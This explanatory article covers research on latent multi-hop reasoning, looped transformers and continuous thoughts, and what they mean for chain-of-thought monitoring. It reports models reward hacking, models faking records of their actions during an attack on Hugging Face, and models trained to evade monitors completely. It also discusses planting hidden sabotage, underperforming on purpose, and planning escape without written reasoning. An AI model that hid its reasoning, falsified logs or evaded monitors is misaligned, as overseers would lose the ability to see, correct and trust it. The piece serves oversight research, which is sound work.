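# Training language models to combine facts without written steps, and what this does to chain-of-thought oversight

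## Combining facts without writing the steps

Language models can usually recall any single fact they have stored, but they do much worse when they have to combine two facts and answer immediately. Researchers use the term "latent composition" for the ability to combine stored facts inside the network without writing an intermediate step. Some try to produce it by changing the text that models train on, and others by changing the models' architecture. Their success would also affect oversight, because one way to supervise AI systems is to read their written reasoning, and a model that can skip a written step gives supervisors less to read.

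*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A model learns that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, and learns Thierry's birthday from other text. It knows both facts, meaning only that it answers correctly when asked for either one alone. But it fails when asked for the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend.

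The friendship and the birthday are atomic facts, meaning that each is a single stored relation. The birthday of Zinedine's closest friend is a composed fact, because it follows from the other two. Thierry, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. If f takes a person to their closest friend and g takes a person to their birthday, the model can compute f(Zinedine) and g(Thierry) but not g(f(Zinedine)). Karmim and colleagues trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people and got 97% accuracy on single facts but about 1% on composed ones. Making the model six times larger did not help.

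### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A small research model may have eight layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 80.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, so the vector at "friend" can carry the information that "Zinedine" came before it. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) builds on earlier research suggesting that models store facts mostly in these feed-forward networks, and each fact in only a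 few neighbouring layers.

A forward pass is one trip through the whole stack of layers. At the top, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom. Within a pass, information moves only upwards. Layer 20 can use layer 10's output, but layer 10 can't use layer 20's because it finishes before layer 20 begins.

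A model can get around this by writing out its working before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. It can first write "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry". The name is then part of the input on the next pass, so every layer can use it, including the layers that hold Thierry's birthday. In an ordinary transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact as part of its case for reading chains of thought.

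### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. They measured it as the share of composed questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both of the underlying single-fact questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 80 out of 100 questions but answers only 30 of those 80 composed questions correctly, its gap is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The other 20 questions are excluded so that the gap doesn't include errors caused by not knowing a fact.

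Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models using four tasks, one of which asked for the capital of the country where a given park is located. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models, and there was none between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps, but the difference varied. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its non-reasoning counterpart.

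Real-world questions make these numbers hard to interpret. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer Yoko Ono because her name often appears near the song's, without using the fact that John Lennon performed it. For this reason, many experiments use invented people like Zinedine and Thierry, with each fact in its own document.

A model that fails to combine invented facts may still be able to combine other facts. Balesni and colleagues taught models two invented facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The models, including GPT-4o, scored at chance on questions that combined the two facts. Models of the same kind often succeeded when one of the facts came from their original training. For example, after fine-tuning on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite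 programming language.

Large models can do some of this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test in which models had to combine facts they already knew and answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, got 60% of two-hop questions right (those that need two lookups, like the one about Zinedine) and 34% of three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5. The gap varies a good deal between models, and is not always smaller in newer ones.

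### Why the second lookup comes too late

Suppose a model has to complete "The birthday of Zinedine's closest friend is" in a single forward pass. In the early layers, attention brings information from "Zinedine" and "closest" to the position of "friend", and the vector there comes to represent Thierry. Over the middle layers, attention carries this result to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce the answer, and only then can the model look up Thierry's birthday.

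But the model learned that birthday from sentences that contain the name Thierry. In those sentences, the name is present from the first layer, so the low layers can look up the birthday immediately. If only those low layers store the birthday, the forward pass has already gone through them by the time the model works out the name, and the remaining layers can't look up the birthday.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* after studying six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. They used a technique called Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one run into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. On questions that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 8 of 40 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. Models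 had often found the bridge entity even on questions they got wrong, where it was readable in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. In four of the six models, it became readable at a later layer on failed questions than on successful ones, though in one of the four the difference was a fraction of a layer.

*Hopping Too Late* also reports a more direct test. The researchers recorded a vector at a late layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer so that the low layers could act on it. The models then correctly answered between 32% and 66% of the questions they had failed, depending on the model and on the word whose vector was moved. This is good evidence that the missing fact was often in the model but out of reach. It is weaker evidence of how many failures lateness explains, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pairing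 of layers produced the right answer, and they could only recognise the right pairing because they already had the answer.

A successful case shows the same order of events. *MicroLens* (2026), a paper about a tool for reading a model's vectors layer by layer, follows Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model, as it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" becomes readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. It reaches the last word of the prompt at layer 23, and "Austin" follows at layer 26. Swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" makes the model answer Sacramento. The swap is stronger evidence than the readings because it shows that the model uses the state to find the capital.

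The late layers do not also hold Thierry's birthday because ordinary training rarely requires it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented relations. On single facts, the lower layers had computed the answer by layer 5, and a fixed linear transformation reproduced almost everything the remaining layers did as they passed it to the output. On composed questions, the same kind of transformation fitted much less well, because the upper layers had to bring in the bridge entity and compute something new from it. They learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step of some composed question in training. When the second step needed a fact that the model had seen only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training ran.

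Zhang and Chen (2026) state in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that in any stack of distinct layers, the second lookup cannot reuse the machinery of the first and needs its own copy of each fact. Thierry's birthday would have to be stored in an early layer for questions about Thierry, and again in a later layer for questions about Zinedine's friend. The architecture allows this extra copy. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) closed the gap in a small standard transformer by training it on composed examples for most of the facts and also on each atomic fact in the position it would occupy as a second step.

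Looking up the first fact too late is probably not the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues calculate that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the friendship would be stored below the birthday about half the time, and a model should then answer roughly half of its composed questions correctly. Their models did no better than chance. They next tried to force the order in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by training its lower layers on the facts needed first and its middle layers on the facts needed second. Scores on composed questions stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged the model's recall of single facts, which makes the result somewhat harder to interpret, but storing facts in the right order was clearly not enough.

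The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason. A middle layer that learned Thierry's birthday from ordinary sentences learned to respond to his printed name as processed by the layers below. It may not respond to a vector for Thierry that those layers assembled at the word "friend". If so, the model stores the fact in the right place but fails to retrieve it. This remains a guess because the two experiments used very different models.

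The step-by-step order also breaks down in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops that models had answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject, between layers 5 and 6. They propose that early layers recall many related items at once and that later attention layers select among them. They found no such inversion on two-hop questions, so the step-by-step account still holds for the Zinedine and Thierry example, but it is unclear how far it applies to longer chains. Patchscopes can show that a vector contains an item, but not that the model uses it.

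A correct answer does not prove that the model identified the bridge entity as an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could give the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director in its layers. When the same model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in its layers first. One model can therefore process composed questions with the same logical form in quite different ways.

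### Four families of remedy

Training on composed facts adds questions like the one about Zinedine's friend, or sentences that state the answer, to the training text. The skill is meant to carry over to people who appear there only in atomic facts, but Karmim and colleagues found that in their models it did not. A curriculum arranges training in an order, for instance by starting with fully written steps and deleting them a few at a time until only the answer is left. Looped layers run two or more times within one forward pass, so the low layers run again after Thierry has appeared. Continuous thoughts feed an internal vector back in at the bottom as the next input, where a chain of thought would feed in a written token.

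In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of harmful behaviour so that the developer can block or investigate an action. All four remedies are relevant to this monitoring because each tries to make written steps unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues warn that models able to reason at length in internal vectors might not need to put any of their thinking into words.

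## The case for training models to reason without writing

Researchers who build looped models and continuous thoughts argue for them mostly on grounds of efficiency and capability. Written steps take time and money, and each word keeps only part of the information in the model's internal state. A model that can't combine facts without writing uses its knowledge unreliably. Looping also gets more computation out of the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these arguments rest on arithmetic or proof, and others depend on how trained models behave.

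### The cost of written steps

A chain of thought of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 forward passes, one after another, before the answer begins. Many leading reasoning models write thousands of tokens per query (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). Memory use also grows, because the model keeps a record of every earlier token, which it uses in attention.

Shorter chains reduce all of this. *OneLatent* (2026) describes a model that replaces its whole chain of thought with a single internal vector. This compressed the reasoning more than eightyfold on two sets of logic problems, though the benefit was smaller on arithmetic-heavy tasks.

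Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that their looped model can learn from ordinary text, while a model that reasons in writing has to learn from long worked examples. Continuous thoughts, however, are hard to train and need an extensive curriculum made from existing written chains, according to *Turbo Connection* (2026).

Looping doesn't necessarily reduce computation. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, point out that a model writing a chain processes only the newest token on each pass, whereas a looped transformer reprocesses the whole text on every loop. They estimate that a loop and a written token take about the same time, because a chip writing tokens spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A looped model is therefore faster only if it needs fewer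 loops than the written chain has tokens.

Writing out reasoning clearly takes extra computation, but whether a model can answer as well without it has to be tested. On arithmetic word problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that written reasoning still produced better answers.

### What a single word leaves out

A forward pass ends with a vector of several thousand numbers, but the lowest layers receive only one new token on the next pass. Geiping and colleagues write that this "appears wasteful". In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) quantify the loss. A token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one item out of roughly 33,000. A vector of 2,560 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many.

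That ratio compares storage space, much of which may hold nothing useful. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a more careful comparison, which counts only the bits that can be reliably recovered from each number and allows for written steps several tokens long. If each of the 2,560 numbers carries one reliable bit and a written step takes 20 tokens, the vector can hold 2,560 bits and the written step 300, a ratio of less than nine. Both capacities are upper limits, and a trained model may use far less.

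An ordinary transformer also keeps more of its internal state than the argument implies, because attention can read the vectors at earlier positions. *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) points out that what is lost is in the last layer's output.

A more specific claim is that a continuous thought can hold several candidate next steps at once. Suppose a prompt lists who passes messages to whom, and asks which of two people a message from Zinedine can reach. Zinedine passes messages to Thierry and Lilian. A model reasoning in writing has to pick one of them, follow that path, and perhaps come back for the other, but a vector can represent both. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can solve this problem, known as graph reachability, by following all the paths together in a breadth-first search.

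In the construction, each person has a vector at right angles to everyone else's, and the search starts from Zinedine's. At each step, attention compares the current thought with the sender in every link and adds the receiver if the thought already contains the sender. The feed-forward network then removes faint traces of people the search hasn't reached and gives the others equal weight. After c steps, the thought is the sum of the vectors of everyone within c links of Zinedine, divided by the square root of their number to keep its length constant. The model answers with whichever of the two candidates is more strongly present in the final thought.

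This takes about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the number of links between its two most distant points. The best known result for written chains, in a transformer of fixed depth, needs a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of people. But Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave open whether a written chain has to be that long. Their construction also needs vectors about as long as the vocabulary, much longer than those of real language models. And because the prompt contains all the links, the result covers search but doesn't show that a model can retrieve stored facts this way.

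Xu and Sato extended the comparison to other problems. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but these can be done in three rounds of four, two and one. A written chain needs one step for each operation, in this case seven, while latent methods such as looped models and chains of continuous thoughts need only one for each round, in this case three. Xu and Sato proved that latent methods can therefore solve some problems in fewer steps than any written chain could, provided that certain classes of parallel circuits differ in power, as complexity theorists generally assume. However, the size of the latent model has to grow with the number of operations. In one of their tests, combining a sequence of 64 operations, a looped model reached full accuracy with six loops, and a written chain reached it with 32 steps.

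Xu and Sato also found problems on which writing has the advantage. When a model writes, it can choose its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and so estimate a quantity from many trials. The latent steps in their analysis involve no randomness. Under another standard assumption, they proved that a written chain can approximate the answers to some counting problems that latent steps can't, even when both may take a large number of steps. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) explains that the lack of randomness also hinders reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, because every attempt at a question follows the same path and there are no alternatives to explore. It proposes drawing several tokens at random and merging them into one vector.

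Only experiments can show whether trained models search in this way. Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a small model and found that its continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of reachable points, most strongly those at the edge of the search. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short in larger models trained on the same kind of puzzle, the answers almost never changed. When they gave models with and without latent steps the same training data, the advantage of the latent steps nearly disappeared. They acknowledge that the models might search while reading the prompt. Their results don't affect the proof, but they weaken the claim that parallel search explains the good scores.

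### Knowledge that a model can't combine

The reliability argument starts with failures like the one in the Zinedine example. A developer who tests a model on individual facts learns little about whether it can combine them. Writing out the steps helps only when the model writes the right one. If nothing prompts the model to mention Thierry, his birthday won't affect its output. Each written step also comes from a forward pass that may itself have to combine facts.

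Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, want models to learn to combine facts without written steps during pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn from ordinary text. They object that chain of thought postpones reasoning to a later stage. In controlled tests of Ouro, their family of looped models, looping improved performance on tasks that required combining facts but didn't increase how much knowledge a model could store, which stayed at about two bits per parameter.

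A plausible reason is that a looped model can reuse its existing copy of a fact, so it doesn't need a second copy in its higher layers. But this argument depends on experimental evidence that the failure matters in large models, which can already combine some facts, and that the remedy works for facts that training never combined.

### More computation from the same parameters

The looped model of Geiping and colleagues has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers take in the text, four run in a loop, and two produce the output. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Training used nearly as much computation as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have, but looping requires less memory for parameters and less traffic between chips. Geiping and colleagues also hope that a model with few parameters and a lot of computation will learn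 general methods of solving problems and memorise less.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this contrast between reasoning and memorising, starting with addition. A single layer couldn't add 32 three-digit numbers at all, but when looped 12 times it was right 99.6% of the time, almost as often as a model with 12 distinct layers.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The table compares a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters with a 4-layer model that was either run once or looped six times. The looped version has the same number of parameters as the small model but does as much computation as the large one. The last column gives the share of the gap between the small and large models that looping closed.

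| Accuracy on | 24 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, looped six times | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 11.2% | 1.8% | 6.7% | 52% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 33.9% | 13.8% | 26.2% | 61% |
| Maths word problems | 29.3% | 9.7% | 24.8% | 77% |
| Artificial reasoning exercises | 47.5% | 19.4% | 56.9% | 133% |

Looping helped everywhere, but it helped reasoning more than recall. A 12-layer model looped twice beat the 24-layer model on maths, by 34.3% to 29.3%, but was clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Each doubling of depth through looping added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each extra loop helped less than the one before.

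This pattern depends partly on which layers repeat. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a model, it closed 94% of the gap on questions answered from memory and 62% on maths, so looped models need not be poor at recall.

### How loops can simulate a chain of thought

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that for any ordinary transformer that writes T tokens in succession, the last of which is its answer, there is a looped transformer that reaches the same answer in T loops without writing the tokens in between. The looped transformer receives the same question followed by T blank tokens. It needs a fixed number of extra layers, some extra attention machinery, and longer vectors, whose added length grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

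The proof relies on the fact that writing a chain of thought is already a kind of loop, since the same layers run again for each new token. The looped model has to do the same computation inside the network, without writing the tokens. Suppose the ordinary model answers the question about Zinedine's closest friend by writing "Thierry" and then the birthday, each counted as one token. The looped model gets the same question and two blanks.

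On the first loop, the layers compute what the ordinary model would have written next. The extra feed-forward layers pick the most probable token, "Thierry", and produce the vector this token would have at the bottom of the network. An extra attention layer copies the vector one place to the right, into the first blank. On the second loop, the low layers process Thierry's name as if someone had typed it and look up his birthday, and the result moves into the second blank. A counter at each position tracks the loops and locks the question and the filled blanks. Later blanks may change in the meantime, but later loops overwrite them.

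The theorem assumes that numbers have fixed precision and that the ordinary model always picks its most probable token. Xu and Sato found that the theorem does not directly extend to models that choose tokens at random, as deployed models often do.

The theorem also counts each token as a step, so a chain of 2,000 tokens needs 2,000 loops. The Ouro models use four loops, and Geiping and colleagues report their main results with up to 32, although both models repeat their loops for every token they write. The theorem doesn't show that so few loops could replace a long chain of thought. It also doesn't use the extra room in a vector, because the construction passes on the vector of a single word each time. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that real looped models could do better, since each loop can produce a separate thought at every position, but they didn't prove this.

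The theorem also doesn't cover training. Saunshi and colleagues show that suitable parameters exist by specifying them, but a real model has to find its parameters through many small adjustments and may end up with quite different ones. Xu and Sato needed a curriculum to train looped models on some of their tasks, and found continuous thoughts even harder to train. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) accepts the theoretical promise of continuous reasoning but questions its practical benefits so far.

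### Replies on the loss of readable working

Zhu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate states no longer correspond to explanations a person can read, and *OneLatent* lists reduced transparency among its limitations.

One reply is that the reasoning never took place in the written text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal vectors can indicate whether its answer will be correct before the relevant reasoning appears in the text. It also cites experiments in which adjusting a few internal features improved reasoning without any written steps. These findings are good evidence that the text is an incomplete record of the reasoning, but they don't show that it is useless to an overseer, particularly on long problems, where an ordinary model relies on its written intermediate results.

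Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Ouro's successive internal states agree with its final answers better than written chains of thought do. They take this as a sign that the internal steps produce the answer rather than justify it afterwards. Even if they are right, people can't read those steps without tools. Dilgren and Wiegreffe are more hopeful about such tools because they recovered the expected steps from many correct answers.

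Other researchers propose keeping written reasoning for the cases that need it. *Beyond Words* (2025) suggests that models should reason mainly in internal states and put their reasoning into words only where interpretability is essential. *The Latent Space* (2026) describes hybrid systems that alternate between internal and written reasoning, and Geiping and colleagues present looping as compatible with written chains of thought. A developer who combines the two has to decide in advance which situations call for writing. A model that loops before each word can also do more of its reasoning between written steps.

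## The case for keeping the reasoning in writing

Many researchers want developers to be cautious about these methods because they regard the written chain of thought as the best available way to see what a model is doing. Korbak and colleagues state this position most fully. Their paper's 41 authors signed as individuals and include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

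The paper's case starts from the fact that reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models for a correct final answer and usually doesn't grade the working that led to it. If a model plans to cheat, training may penalise signs of the plan in the answer but not in the working, so the working can still show the plan. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored.

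In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). The models had faked some records of their actions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, argues that with extensive hidden reasoning they could have built a whole false account (*Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026).

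The written reasoning did not stop the attack. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that many people think better monitoring would have let OpenAI step in much sooner. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that chains of thought help people reconstruct misbehaviour than that they help prevent it.

### The depth argument

Developers could read a model's chain of thought and still worry that the important reasoning happened outside it. The depth argument is meant to address this worry for difficult tasks.

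The argument's first premise is that information in an ordinary transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only through a written token. The second premise is that each layer does a limited amount of work, so one pass through the layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps, where each step needs the result of the one before. If a task needs more dependent steps than that, the model has to write something down and read it back.

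*The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), an essay by one of the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing to work out, in a model with 100 layers. The model needs at least 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 passes. Between passes, its results have to return from the last layer to the first as text, which happens nine times over 10 passes. An overseer who reads the text early enough might see a tenth of the plan and stop the model there.

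If the developer loops the whole stack twice, each pass has a depth of 200 layers, and the plan needs only five passes and four returns through text. With ten loops, the model can finish the plan in a single pass and write nothing until the end. An ordinary model with 1,000 separate layers could do the same, so the argument counts against any large increase in depth, with or without loops. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

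Only steps that have to happen in sequence count towards the 1,000. A model can do other steps in parallel, as in the earlier example of adding eight numbers, so a task that looks long may need few sequential steps.

The arithmetic also guarantees only nine tokens of text, which at about 15 bits each hold about 135 bits, far too little for a readable account of a plan. In practice, reasoning models write thousands of tokens. They fall well short of one useful step per layer, so they have to start writing long before they reach the limit set by their depth. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, has 80 layers and still often fails to combine two facts without written steps.

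The four families of remedy affect this gap between what the layers allow and what the model can do in different ways. Training on composed facts, or with a curriculum that removes written steps, can bring an ordinary model closer to its limit but can't raise the limit. Looped layers raise it by the number of extra layers each pass goes through. Continuous thoughts raise it with every vector the model feeds back, because each vector returns a late result to the early layers without any text.

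The argument also assumes that people can understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't ensure this, because a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues rely instead on pre-training, in which models learn to use words roughly as people do. They define the externalized reasoning property as the combination of two claims, that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The the second claim is less secure than the first, because earlier research found that language models trained only on outcomes can drift away from legible English, and developers now do much more training of this kind.

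The premise that written tokens carry a model's long reasoning may fail for some looped models. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) describes designs in which different loops share the model's record of earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. An early loop on a new token can then read what a late loop computed for a previous one. The model would still need to write tokens to make room for long reasoning, but the reasoning could pass through the shared record while the tokens were meaningless filler. Limiting the number of loops per token would not prevent this.

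### Reasoning that must be written and reasoning that tends to be

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so. In the Zinedine example, a model that can't combine the two facts internally has to write "Thierry" before it can give the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend. If its developer trains it to combine them without writing, it may still write "Thierry" out of habit. The text looks the same, but an overseer can conclude less from it. Before the training, if the name was missing, the model had probably not worked out the birthday, but now it could have done so without writing the name.

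Reading the reasoning a model writes out of habit can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the habit can change without any change in architecture, for instance if training penalises long chains of thought or if the model learns that someone is monitoring it. Korbak reports in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, that models told to keep certain information out of their reasoning often fail, which is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's more recent tests, covered in a later section, are less reassuring.

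The distinction also helps explain some evidence that chains of thought are unreliable. In some experiments, models gave reasons that had little to do with how they reached their answers. Korbak thinks researchers have made too much of these results because the experiments often used tasks that the models could do without writing. On such tasks, the text need not play any part in producing the answer. He cites work by Google DeepMind and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggesting that the text becomes more faithful as tasks get harder.

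*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds a safety case on this difference. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the danger is that a model copies itself off its developer's servers. The developer would first show through testing that the model can't do this without its chain of thought, then show that a monitor detects when the model writes out reasoning about escaping. The written reasoning can be incomplete, inaccurate or partly irrelevant, as long as the model can't plan the escape without the monitor detecting it.

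Better latent composition could undermine the first part of this case. A model that can combine more facts and steps internally may become able to plan an escape without writing the plan down, and its written reasoning might not change at all.

It is also difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. If testers block the chain of thought but allow a long reply, the model may reason in the reply, and they will overestimate what it can do silently. If they allow no extra text, they may underestimate it, since evidence cited by Schulz suggests that models can use meaningless filler tokens to do more computation. A model might also do badly on purpose.

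### Hidden motives and simple harms

The depth argument implies that a model must write down some of its reasoning for a hard task, but not that it must write down the incriminating part. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 steps in an act of sabotage are ordinary engineering, and only 50 concern the decision to plant a flaw and where to hide it. A 100-layer model could in principle do those 50 within a single pass and write down only the engineering. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read, where the plotter can still write down train times but must leave out the purpose of the trips.

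Korbak and colleagues accept this limitation and warn against a false sense of safety. A model may often need to reason at length about sabotage to carry it out, particularly when it has to anticipate how people will look for it, but this would have to be tested for each kind of attack and doesn't follow from the number of layers.

A model might also write down the incriminating part in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. Schulz describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing amounts of help in evading a monitor. Instructions with a specific plan had some success, an automated search for strategies did better, and enough reinforcement learning against the monitor let models evade it completely. Developers don't normally train models to evade monitors, but they may do so by accident if they reward reasoning for looking acceptable.

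Some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. An agent that already has authority to approve payments could approve a fraudulent one in a single step. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. They also expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. These cases need other safeguards, such as limits on what an agent may do without approval.

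### The pressure to follow

The second argument for restraint is that one developer's choice can influence the others. It became prominent in September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looped layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the 41 authors, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

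A developer that gives up some legibility gets a cheaper or more capable model, while the loss of oversight affects everyone exposed to the model. Competitors then have to accept worse performance or give up legibility too. Kahn reports that looping saves 50% to 90% of computation, but he doesn't name the studies, and looping doesn't always save computation, as the previous section explained. Hiding the reasoning also helps a developer commercially, since it stops competitors from copying a model's abilities by training on its reasoning.

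Hashim reports that some people object to any step that might weaken monitoring, however small, because they want a norm that no company ever trades monitoring for performance. A strict rule is easier to check than a judgement about how much looping is acceptable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) says that a developer under competitive pressure could easily increase the number of loops, and quotes Greenblatt's concern that a low depth today is consistent with it being easy to increase later.

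Developers have reasons to limit how much processing a model does for each token. In the experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, each extra loop through the model's layers helped less than the one before. Loops also use computation, and *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more processing for each token and more tokens. But these limits reflect current training methods, and a better method could make more processing per token worthwhile.

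In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, a fictional company makes a version of this shift in March 2027, when it adds internal vectors to its model's written scratchpad, a breakthrough called neuralese recurrence. Thomas Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had expected that if AI systems became misaligned, their chains of thought would reveal it and make a sensible response from companies and governments more likely. When he read the first reports about Astra, he feared that this evidence would disappear. He called Pachocki's clarification great news, but urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and interpretability.

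So far, the evidence for a race consists mainly of one company's limited use of one technique. Developers also have some reason not to race, since a developer that can't monitor its models will itself find it harder to use them safely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. Pachocki was worried that confused reporting could itself start a race, because competitors have less reason to hold back if they believe OpenAI has already stopped.

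In an exchange collected in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that written reasoning was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that coordinating everyone around it is a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replies that eventual failure is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. Achiam's objection is a good reason not to depend on the chain of thought alone, but a weaker reason to give it up early, unless protecting it takes effort away from something better.

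### What they ask of developers and governments

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They don't ask for a ban, but a company that adopts an architecture without a readable chain of thought would explain the decision in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing and risks. They also warn that an unconditional commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as training models to reason in safer ways.

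In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It also advises against training chains of thought to look nice, and it doesn't recommend making them public because that could put developers under pressure to tidy them up.

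The wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. Developers adopt looped layers because they expect them to improve performance or cost, so all else is rarely equal. The brief also says that other considerations may override its recommendations. The Forum's text states a preference rather than a redline, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".

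Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) focuses on what companies should disclose. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It also covers internal research prototypes that meet this threshold, because a company can abandon a worrying design more easily before it has built a product around it.

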